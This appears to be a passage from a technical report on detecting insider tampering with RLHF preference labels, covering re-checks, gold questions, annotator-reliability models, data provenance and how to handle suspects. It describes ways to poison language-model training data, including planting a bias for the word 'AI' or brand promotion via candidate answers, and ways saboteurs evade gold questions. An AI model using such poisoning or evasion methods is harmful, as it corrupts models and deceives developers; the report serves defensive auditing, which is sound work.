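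The auditor therefore also needs to check a random sample of the 94,625 labels that the screen did not flag. If 100 of them were flipped, a 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 2,790 labels, assuming the checks make no errors. Without the screen, the auditor would need to check about 2,950. The screen hardly reduces the sample, but it may find tampering that is too small for the random sample to catch.

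Flags can also be more informative when counted for each annotator than when examined one at a time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest annotator with 500 labels would have about 25 flagged, and a saboteur who flipped 50 of them would have about 62. That difference would almost certainly be enough to identify the saboteur, whereas re-checking all 500 labels had only a 15% chance of doing so. At the 34% false-alarm rate from the length test, the counts would be 168 and 191, and the chance of detection would fall to about 10%. Both detection estimates assume that the screen flags all honest annotators equally often, but an honest annotator with unusual tastes would have more labels flagged.

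The auditor should not delete flagged labels automatically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

If the auditor draws the random sample from the whole dataset, the sample can also be used to test the screen. With 500 flips in the dataset, 2,950 random checks would find about 15, and a screen with an 80% catch rate should have flagged about 12 of them. If the screen had flagged only two, the auditor would know that it was missing most of the flips.

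## Testing annotators with hidden questions and shared items

Besides re-checking and screening existing labels, a developer can test annotators as they work, by hiding gold questions among the ordinary comparisons or giving the same comparison to several annotators.

### Choosing, hiding and scoring gold questions

Gold questions largely avoid the problem of honest disagreement, because the developer picks comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose each of the 200 annotators in the worked example answers 50 gold questions on top of their 500 ordinary comparisons, and an honest annotator gets 97% of the gold questions right, the rate assumed earlier for clear-cut comparisons. If the developer fails anyone who makes eight or more mistakes, the chance that at least one honest annotator fails is only about 2%.

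| Annotator | Average mistakes in 50 gold questions | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| Flips a random tenth of labels | 6.2 | 28% |
| Flips a random fifth | 10.9 | 88% |
| Flips every label | 48.5 | Almost 100% |

Fifty ordinary re-checks, with 75% agreement and a similar false-alarm rate, would have only about a 2% chance of catching the annotator who flips a fifth of their labels.

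Advice on how many gold questions to use varies. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb from tasks such as guessing prices, which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels each person provides. For a person who provides 500 labels, that is about 22 gold questions.

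Some projects write gold questions specially. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used answers written to deserve a low rating on a particular quality. The project removed annotators who repeatedly failed and had other people redo their work. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase. The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several different quality checks. However, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers use people to evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 6% of papers reported filtering steps such as attention checks.

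*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from the group that proposed self-consistency monitoring, is the most detailed work on gold questions for preference data. The paper sets two criteria. A gold question needs a clear answer, because a wrong answer to a close call is weak evidence about the annotator. It also has to look like the ordinary comparisons, or annotators can recognize it and make an effort only on the gold questions.

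To find such questions in the data itself, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keep the ones on which it is most certain:

certainty = 2 × |1/2 − p|

The model's probability that people prefer the first answer is p. A comparison with a p of 99% has a certainty of 0.98, and one with a p of 55% has a certainty of 0.10. Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets with a reward model from the company Skywork. The model matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of comparisons in most of the datasets. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates and that a developer use between a few tens and a hundred of them.

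They tested the second criterion on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Ninety annotators each made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were gold questions. Half the annotators got gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the basic payment depended on an attention check.

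| Type of gold question | Accuracy on ordinary questions, passed both gold questions | Accuracy, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The natural-looking questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better, but the evidence is weak. Each person answered only seven ordinary questions, so the gaps amount to 0.8 and 0.5 of a question per person. As far as anyone knows, nobody in the experiment was trying to sabotage the data.

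### Annotators who aim for the pass mark

The same paper analyses annotators who want the bonus but don't want to work harder than they must. In textbook statistics, the person taking the test behaves the same way however long it is. Under that assumption, someone who works as hard as the developer wants can still fail by bad luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. If it is 10% with 50 questions, it is about 1% with 100.

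A strategic annotator reacts to the test. More questions make the score more precise, which lets the annotator ease off towards the pass mark without much risk of losing the bonus. To keep the annotator working at the desired level, the developer has to move the pass mark closer to that level, and this uses up most of the gain in precision. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of failing by bad luck then shrinks only in proportion to:

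1 / √(n × log n)

Starting again from 10% with 50 questions, this rate gives 6.5% with 100, and getting down to 1% takes about 2,500.

The theorem is about lazy annotators, but a saboteur who knows the pass mark can also exploit it. In the worked example, an annotator who flips a random 5% of labels (25 out of 500) makes about four mistakes on the gold questions and passes 96% of the time. The developer should keep the pass mark secret and compare scores across annotators as well as count failures.

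### How saboteurs get past gold questions

Gold questions spread evenly over the dataset rarely catch a saboteur with a narrow aim. For example, an annotator might flip every label on politics, which makes up 2% of the comparisons. On average, one of 50 random gold questions is about politics, and the saboteur gets it wrong. There is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none is. One mistake in 50 looks ordinary, since 78% of honest annotators make at least one. With the pass mark above, this saboteur fails only 0.3% of the time. Each such annotator flips about ten labels, so five could supply the 50 political flips from the earlier example.

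The developer can respond with gold questions on each protected topic. Four on politics would be enough to expose someone who flips every political label. An honest annotator would get three or more of them wrong about 0.01% of the time, while the saboteur would do so 99% of the time. But covering 50 topics this way would take 200 gold questions per annotator.

Topic-specific questions, like re-checks of clear-cut comparisons, do not catch a saboteur who flips labels only on close comparisons. Choosing gold questions with a reward model may even help a saboteur. Skywork's model is public, and anyone who can run it on the comparisons can tell which ones are likely to be gold questions.

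Annotators can also find gold questions by pooling what they see. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a system in which a browser plug-in sends what each worker sees to a shared server. The gold set is small, so the same questions keep coming back, and the system uses this repetition to identify them. According to the paper, the attack still works when the requester randomizes the questions or generates them by computer.

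Annotators who compare notes can identify gold questions especially easily in the worked example, because each ordinary comparison goes to only one annotator. Any comparison that two annotators have both seen must be gold. If the developer gives each annotator a random 50 questions from a pool of 500 gold questions, a group of ten annotators who share everything they see could recognize about 61% of the gold questions that any one of them receives. The developer could use every gold question only once, but 200 annotators would need 10,000 of them. It is cheaper to give many ordinary comparisons to more than one annotator, so that a repeated comparison is no longer necessarily gold.

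*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) reported that workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. But these workers were not saboteurs, who could answer the flagged questions correctly and corrupt only the rest, as the reCAPTCHA attackers planned to do.

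An insider who holds the answer key does not need to work out which questions are tests (see "Protecting the records and acting on a finding"). It is safer for the auditor to select clear-cut comparisons after labelling and re-check those, because then no test questions or answer key exist while the annotators are working.

### Several labels for the same comparison

Giving each comparison to several annotators limits the influence of any one of them. If ten of the 200 annotators are colluding and each comparison gets one label, colluders decide 5% of the comparisons. If each comparison goes to three random annotators, colluders hold a majority on only 0.7%. But this triples the cost of labelling, and the protection depends on random assignment.

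Outsiders can rarely use public preference data to compare how different annotators labeled the same items. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several labels per comparison and also record who gave each one. MultiPref is an exception, with four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons. A dataset's developer has these records and can use them to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

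The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, from the late 1970s. It assumes that every item has an unobserved true label, that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label, and that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. For preferences, the "true label" can only mean the answer that most people would choose. *DAiSEE* (2016), which combined ratings of how engaged people looked in video clips, describes the procedure as a loop. The program estimates each item's label from everyone's answers, works out each annotator's error rates against those estimates, and then estimates the labels again using those error rates. It repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping rule.

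It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single right answer. The information comes from how often annotators agree. Suppose each annotator has one accuracy for all comparisons, p, and let s = 2p − 1, so that s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If mistakes are independent, then for any two annotators:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the comparisons they share, Ann and Cem on 66%, and Ben and Cem on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of Ann's s, so her s is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cem.

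The agreement rates would be the same if the three accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%, because two people who are usually wrong also usually agree. Choosing between the two solutions requires an outside assumption, usually that most annotators do better than chance.

Each vote then gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)) (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020, *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*). Ann's vote counts for 2.2. A lone saboteur who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so each of their votes is evidence for the other answer. The model therefore copes well with saboteurs who act alone. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversaries. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were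 91.0% and 97.0%. In the simulations of *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid-Skene kept the lowest error with up to 40% adversarial annotators, while majority voting degraded sharply.

Honest annotators are not equally accurate on every item, as the simplest version of the model assumes. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, adds a difficulty for each item:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

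In an item response model, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, but half the time on an item with a difficulty of 2. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted such models to six datasets without using the known right answers. On most of them, the estimated abilities closely matched those from models that did use the answers. Accounting for difficulty would help an auditor avoid accusing someone who happened to receive many close comparisons, although preference data has no expert answers against which to test the estimates.

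In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) extend the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons by multiplying the gap between two scores by the annotator's reliability, which runs from 1 for an ideal annotator through 0 for a random guesser to −1 for an adversary. In the earlier example with a gap of 2, an adversary would choose the better item 12% of the time instead of 88%. They used 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older and added several kinds of fake annotators, including some who inverted their answers. Even when 44% of the annotators were fake, methods that estimate reliability, including theirs, held up much better than those that do not.

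Each face in that dataset appears in about 55 comparisons, so its score can be estimated well. In a typical RLHF preference dataset, an answer appears in only one comparison, so the developer would have to take the scores from a reward model, which tampered labels may have corrupted. Shejole and colleagues leave the extension to RLHF for future work.

All these methods summarize a person's work across the whole dataset, so they can miss a saboteur with a narrow aim. If someone with 90% accuracy flips every label on a topic that makes up 2% of their work, their overall accuracy falls only to 88.4%.

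### When annotators collude

The Dawid-Skene model fails when annotators coordinate, because it infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose ten annotators label the same comparisons. Six are honest and right 80% of the time. The other four collude, all giving the right answer on half the comparisons and the same wrong answer on the other half. The honest annotators agree with each other 68% of the time, while the colluders always agree with each other. An honest annotator and a colluder agree half the time, as they would if one of them were guessing. Under the model, the best fit to these figures is that the colluders are always right and the honest annotators are guessing, so it outputs the colluders' answer for every comparison.

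Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators, some of whom colluded by giving the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene dropped quickly to 50%, the level that results when the colluders' answer is accepted on every item they target. Majority voting did better as long as the colluders were in the minority.

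Their own method sorts annotators into two groups using patterns in the table of agreement rates. If honest annotators make independent mistakes, their agreement rates with everyone else follow a simple pattern, which can be described with at most four numbers per person when there are two possible labels. The table doesn't show which group is honest, so the method needs either an honest majority or one annotator whom the developer trusts. With a trusted annotator, it can in principle work even if most annotators are dishonest.

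When 30% of the annotators in the simulation were colluders, the method's accuracy stayed high whatever share of the items they corrupted. It was less accurate when the colluders imitated honest people's ordinary mistakes on the items they left alone. When these imitators corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. A group of annotators who flip only political labels would look much like these colluders.

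Ma and Olshevsky estimate an annotator's accuracy from their agreement with each colleague, discarding the most extreme values before averaging so that a few colluders cannot shift the estimate much. For n annotators with randomly assigned work, the guarantee allows the share of adversaries to be about 1 / (2 ln ln n), which falls so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion annotators. When they added corrupted workers to 17 real datasets, their method made the fewest errors on 16 of them, and on five large ones it still worked when almost half the workers were corrupt. On some datasets without added adversaries, other methods did better. The guarantee assumes that each honest annotator is equally accurate on every item, which does not hold for preferences.

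### Recovering good items when most raters are dishonest

In theory, a developer that can judge a few items itself does not need a majority of its raters to be honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers n raters who score the quality of m items from 0 to 1. A share α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their errors are independent and on average they rank the items roughly as the developer would. The rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The developer wants to use the ratings and its own few judgments to find the best share β of the items.

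Without those trusted judgements, the task is impossible if reliable raters are in the minority. A group of dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, praising bad items as consistently as the reliable raters praise good ones, and no one could tell from the ratings which group was honest. But if a fraction α of raters is reliable, there can be at most 1/α groups of that size, which is five if 20% are reliable. A few trusted judgements are enough to pick out a good group from so few.

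The algorithm starts from a table of ratings with a row for each rater and most of the cells empty. For each rater it picks a set of top items that fits their ratings, while limiting how much the sets can vary across the whole table. Reliable raters largely agree, so their rows come out nearly identical, even though two of them may have rated no items in common. After all the ratings are in, the developer judges some random items, scores each row against these judgements and averages the best rows. The developer waits until then so that dishonest raters cannot adapt to its judgements.

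The theorem states that, with high probability, the chosen items are on average at most about ε worse than the truly best ones, provided that, leaving out constants:

ratings per rater ≥ (m / n) × 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

trusted judgements ≥ ln(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The second formula contains neither m nor n, so the amount of trusted work does not grow with the dataset. The first formula is far more demanding. The table applies both formulas to 100,000 items and 200 raters, with the developer looking for the better half of the items.

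| Reliable raters | Allowed loss of quality (ε) | Trusted judgements | Ratings per rater | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 130 | 1.2 million | 2,400 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 640 | 20 million | 39,000 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 920 | 1.25 billion | 2.5 million |

200 raters can give each item at most 200 ratings, so these requirements cannot be met. The true constants could raise or lower the figures. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the required number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary, but that the number of trusted judgements is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. When there are as many raters as items, they hope that about log(1/α) / (min(α, β) × ε²) ratings per item would be enough. With 80% reliable raters and an ε of 0.1, that would be about 45 ratings per item instead of 39,000, but they left open whether this is achievable.

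The theorem also concerns ratings of single items rather than choices between two answers, so it does not apply directly to preference labels. A developer could have annotators rate each answer separately and derive the preferences from the ratings, but the assumption about reliable raters would still be a problem. Under that assumption, a reliable rater can be harsher or more lenient than the developer, but an honest rater who ranks the answers differently counts as unreliable.

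Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only the average quality of the chosen items, so like the guarantees for robust training, it does little to protect a single topic. Suppose the developer selects the better half of the dataset, and colluders get the worst item chosen every time on a topic that makes up 2% of the dataset. The average quality falls by at most 0.02, well within an ε of 0.1.

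## Protecting the records and acting on a finding

All the checks so far look for labels that misstate someone's judgement. An insider can also bias a model even when every label is honest, by controlling which comparisons and instructions annotators see or which comparisons are kept during cleaning.

### Tampering that leaves every label honest

Deletion is the simplest case. In the worked example, honest annotators preferred the neutral answer in 800 of the 1,000 product recommendations, and an insider cut the neutral answer's lead from 1.39 points to 1.10 by flipping 50 labels. Deleting 200 of the comparisons that the neutral answer won has the same effect, because 600 to 200 is the same ratio as 750 to 250. Even a perfect re-check would find no false labels among the 800 remaining comparisons.

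An insider who controls the candidate answers can bias the data without deleting anything. If the promotional answers are well written and the neutral ones are sloppy, honest annotators will choose the promotional ones, and honest re-checkers will agree. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested how much harm this can do, though in its experiment the bias comes from the model that writes the answers rather than a human insider.

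In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a comparison. In 41.2% of the comparisons, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

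When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. After training with either reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues also tested nine other biases, including sexism and promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and using the reward model to pick the best of several answers amplified all nine. The effect appeared even when only 5% of the comparisons had the pattern and the rest came from the original HH-RLHF.

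This dataset would pass a re-check, because the chosen answers were better. Fresh labels would not solve the problem either. Four outside reward models still picked more answers containing the word "AI" because those answers were better, even though all four preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of answers containing "AI" to 59% and 67%, but answer quality improved much less. The researchers created the link between quality and bias on purpose, and whether it arises in ordinary training is an open question. An insider who chooses or trains the model that writes the answers could also create it.

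Their own detector looks for prompts on which the model's answers fall into two groups with different rewards, but its false-positive rate was 56%. A simple count may serve an auditor better. Counting the word "AI" in chosen and rejected answers would have revealed the imbalance at once, though the auditor has to think of the right feature to count.

An imbalance does not prove tampering. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the answers people choose already differ in style from the ones they reject, and that reward models magnify the difference. On pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. An auditor can use such pairs to test whether a reward model favours a feature that people don't care about.

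### Records from the annotator to the training run

To tell whether someone removed or changed comparisons, the auditor needs a record of the data at each stage. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, names RLHF data among the datasets to protect. It recommends that organizations digitally sign the original data, that anyone who changes it sign the new version, and that the log be append-only, so people can add entries but not alter or remove old ones.

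The guidance also recommends hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single label in the file produces a different code. Applied to preference data, these measures could work as follows:

| Stage | What to record | Tampering it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer issues a comparison | Serial number, both answers, the model that wrote them | Missing or substituted comparisons |
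| Annotator submits a label | Choice, order of the answers on screen, version of the instructions, signature | Later changes to the label |
| Vendor delivers a batch | Hash and number of labels, sent separately from the file | Changes during delivery |
| Data team cleans the data | A new signed entry with a reason for each edit or deletion | Unexplained edits, selective deletion |
| Training code loads the data | Hash and count of the comparisons as loaded | Skipped comparisons, swapped answers |

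A digital signature shows who recorded a label and that nobody has changed it since, but annotators can still sign labels they have deliberately flipped. Signatures also fail if vendor staff can use the annotators' signing keys. The safest arrangement is to send each label straight from the annotator's screen to a log that the developer controls, with a copy to the vendor.

The auditor should reconcile the counts by topic and by winning answer as well as in total. Suppose the data team discards 3,000 of the 100,000 labels for poor quality, and an insider hides the 200 deleted product recommendations among them. The total loss of 3% looks routine, but the discards include 25% of the product recommendations that the neutral answer won and none of those that the promotional answer won. Re-checking a sample of the discarded comparisons would show whether their quality was poor.

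According to NSA and its partners, developers should verify the database's certificate whenever a training run reads from it, and abort the run if the check fails. This check would not catch an engineer whose code swaps the chosen and rejected answers after loading them. To catch that, developers need a hash of the data the model actually trains on, calculated by code that the engineer cannot change.

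Version control for instructions means keeping every version and recording who wrote and who approved each change. If each label is also stored with the version in force at the time, the auditor can compare results before and after an edit. Suppose the neutral answer wins 80% of 500 comparisons under one version and 65% of 500 under the next. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The edit may be legitimate, so someone who did not write it has to read it and decide whether it reflects what the developer wants. People who re-check labels should work from a separately approved copy of the instructions, or they will repeat the effect of a corrupt edit.

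### Two-person approval and separate roles

Edits to labels or instructions should require a second person's approval. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, calls this dual authorization. The control's text, reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, describes it as a way to reduce insider risk and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Approving every label this way would be far too slow, but edits after submission should be rare enough to make it practical.

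The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* quotes a control on separation of duties, under which the people who manage access to a system do not also manage its audits. In a label audit, the people who manage annotators should not hold the gold answers, and whoever holds the gold answers should not be able to edit labels. The auditor needs to read everything but should be able to change only the audit's own files.

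The auditor is then an insider whom nobody checks. A dishonest auditor could report a mismatch as a match, so a third person should repeat part of the work. If an auditor conceals 30 mismatches among 5,000 re-checks, repeating a random 5% of them has a 79% chance of including at least one. The third person can also reverse 40 clear-cut labels in the auditor's copy of the data, leaving the training data unchanged. At 97% agreement, an honest auditor should report about 39 of them. Some of the 40 should be on protected topics, since an auditor who is hiding manipulation only on those topics would still report the others.

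### What official guidance covers

The joint guidance is the most specific official document on feedback data, but some of its advice suits other kinds of data better. It recommends removing statistical outliers before training, which in preference data would remove honest annotators who disagree with the majority. It also suggests that gradual changes in a system's performance usually come from natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attacker. But an insider who flips a few labels a week would cause a gradual change that looks like drift.

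NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, includes practice PW.3. Under PW.3, according to AI Era's *NIST SP 800-218A*, developers should confirm the integrity of training and "aligning" data before use and check it for signs of poisoning and tampering.

NIST is still preparing more detailed controls. Its outline (NIST, 2026) includes a volume for AI developers, and the whole series is due in 2027. The candidate controls for the first volume, on predictive AI, include limits on who can make changes, integrity checks and records of where data came from. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the US government's new name for AI is "Super Intelligence") still listed the controls for developers as a proposed use case. A separate NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity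 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is also still a draft.

Guidance on insider threats mostly concerns people and access. CISA updated its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, and accounts of the new material on AI differ. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a warning that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the material more narrowly, as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive. None of this guidance sets a number of labels to check or a threshold for suspicion.

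Developers seem to publish little about how they protect preference labels. The reviewer rules that 404 Media obtained are more detailed than most official statements, but they cover annotators' use of chatbots, not altered records.

### The first steps after a hit

When an audit finds a suspicious label, the developer should preserve the evidence before anyone questions the suspect. It should copy the dataset, the logs, every version of the instructions and the training code to storage that neither the suspect nor the suspect's managers can change. Another NIST control, set out in Tenable's *800-53 AU-9(5)*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain, according to research cited by CISA and reported by Security Today. An investigation could outlast the labelling contract, so the developer should keep the records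 after the contract ends.

Next, the auditor compares the suspicious label with the one the annotator originally signed. If they differ, someone changed the label later, and the auditor now suspects whoever had access to it rather than the annotator. If they match, the auditor enlarges the sample to include the annotator's other topics, other annotators' work on the same topic, and the rest of the delivery batch.

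| Where the extra mismatches are | Possible tampering | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, all topics | An annotator who flips labels at random | Carelessness, or a misunderstanding of the task |
| One annotator, one topic | An annotator with a narrow aim | Unusual taste or specialist knowledge |
| One batch, many annotators | Someone who edited the batch | A software fault that swapped answers |
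| One topic, many annotators | Someone who edited labels by topic | Re-checkers with different views or instructions |

The auditor should exclude the labels that first raised suspicion from later tests. With 200 annotators, somebody's early results will look bad by chance, and including them would make an innocent person look guilty. The auditor should write down the annotator's suspected aim and then test for it on labels that nobody has re-checked.

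### Testing whether the errors lean one way

Suppose the vendor lets annotators specialize, and one of them labelled 80 of the 1,000 product recommendations. The auditor suspects this annotator of favouring the promotional answer and has all 80 re-checked. The re-checker disagrees with 40 of the labels, and in 34 of those cases the annotator chose the promotional answer while the re-checker chose the neutral one.

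If the annotator is honest and has the same tastes as the re-checkers, the mismatches should split about evenly, even though most people prefer the neutral answer. The chance that the annotator picks the promotional answer and the re-checker the neutral one is 20% × 80%, or 16%. The chance of the reverse is 80% × 20%, which is also 16%. Each mismatch is therefore like a fair coin toss, and the probability of at least 34 out of 40 in the suspected direction is:

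[C(40, 34) + C(40, 35) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2^40 = 4,598,479 / 1,099,511,627,776

C(40, 34) is the number of ways to choose 34 mismatches out of 40. The probability is about 0.0004%, or one in 239,000. This is weaker evidence if the auditor went looking for a pattern. If the auditor tested 200 annotators on 50 topics, in both directions, the probability of getting at least one result this extreme by chance would be up to about 8%.

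Even without such a search, the test rules out only the explanation that the annotator chose honestly and shared the re-checkers' tastes. Random guessing also produces errors that lean one way when most people prefer the same answer. A guessing annotator picks the promotional answer half the time, and the re-checker prefers the neutral answer in 80% of those cases.

| Annotator | Expected mismatches for the promotional answer | Expected mismatches for the neutral answer |
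|---|---|---|
| Honest, same tastes as the re-checkers | 13 | 13 |
| Guesses every time | 32 | 8 |
| Flips two-fifths of honest choices for the neutral answer | 33 | 8 |
| Observed | 34 | 6 |

The evidence fits a careless annotator about as well as a saboteur. If the annotator guesses every time, there is a 29% chance that at least 34 of 40 mismatches favour the promotional answer. An honest annotator who likes product suggestions and chooses them half the time would produce a similar pattern.

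Other evidence can distinguish between these explanations. Repeated comparisons help tell guessing from a stable preference. Someone who guesses on every topic will also agree with re-checkers only half the time on topics unrelated to the promotion. A person with unusual tastes can usually explain their choices, while a saboteur might choose the promotional answer even when it contains an obvious factual error. The signed record can show whether the annotator was following an older version of the instructions, or whether the promotional answer always appeared first on the screen.

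The re-checkers, rather than the annotator, may be biased, especially if they know what the auditor suspects. Someone else may have used the annotator's account. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account when the credentials are legitimate.

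### Quarantine, re-label, retrain or accept

The developer can protect the model before knowing who is to blame. The first step is to quarantine the suspected annotator's labels, keeping them in the record but out of training. The quarantine should cover all 80, along with their labels on any other topic that looks wrong. Removing only the 34 that favour the promotional answer would bias the data towards the re-checkers' view.

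Re-labelling on this scale takes little time. At the 1.92 minutes per comparison that *JudgmentBench* recorded, annotators could re-label the 80 comparisons in under three hours and all 1,000 product recommendations in about 32. The new annotators should receive the comparisons at random and without the old labels. If the fault lies in the instructions or the candidate answers, the developer has to correct those first, or the new labels would repeat the bias.

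If a reward model has already been trained on the suspect labels, the developer can train a second one without them and compare how the two score new product recommendations. If the difference is large, the developer needs to retrain the main model from a version that predates the labels. Training the finished model further on corrected comparisons would be quicker, but the developer would then have to show that the bias was gone, including on prompts nobody thought to test.

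Accepting the data makes sense when the cause is innocent and the labels are valid, as with an honest annotator who has unusual tastes. It is harder to justify when sabotage is suspected. In the example, flipping two-fifths of the roughly 64 honest choices for the neutral answer changes about 26 labels, just above the 25 that can be tolerated for this topic. Even a smaller number would be a reason to look further, because someone willing to flip ten labels may have flipped others that the audit missed.

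### Accusing an annotator

The developer needs much stronger evidence to dismiss an annotator than to quarantine labels, because a mistaken accusation can make someone lose their job, while quarantining 80 good labels by mistake wastes a few hours of work.

Suppose one of the 200 annotators is a saboteur, and a test catches 95% of saboteurs but also fails 5% of honest people. On average, ten honest annotators will fail along with the saboteur, so a person who fails has only about a 9% chance of being guilty. With the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.025%, the chance of guilt rises to 95%. But if only one dataset in ten contains a saboteur, that chance drops to about 66%, even with the strict test. Differences in taste between honest annotators would lower the true figure further.

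Security Today reports that CISA recommends sending insider cases to a group drawn from security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams. Such a group can consider evidence that a statistician doesn't have, such as access logs or a dispute over pay. CISA's *Insider Threat* bases its assessments on behaviour. That limit is useful here because an annotator's politics or nationality is not evidence that they flipped a label.

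Annotators who face dismissal should hear the reasons and have a chance to reply, but a full explanation could teach future saboteurs how to avoid detection. The developer can show the annotator the disputed comparisons, their recorded choices and the instructions that those choices seem to contradict. It can withhold the gold questions, pass marks, sampling rates and the way it screens for suspicious labels.

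This compromise works best when the case rests on re-checks made after labelling. The developer can show an annotator ten re-checked comparisons without revealing much that would help anyone in future, but gold questions become useless once they are shown. The developer should therefore re-check some of a person's ordinary labels before relying on gold questions to dismiss that person.

Someone outside the original audit should handle any appeal and have the disputed comparisons judged again by people who don't know which answer the annotator chose. In the example, the annotator might say the promotional answers were more useful because they named a product the user could buy. If several of the new judges agree with the annotator, the developer has probably found a gap in its instructions.
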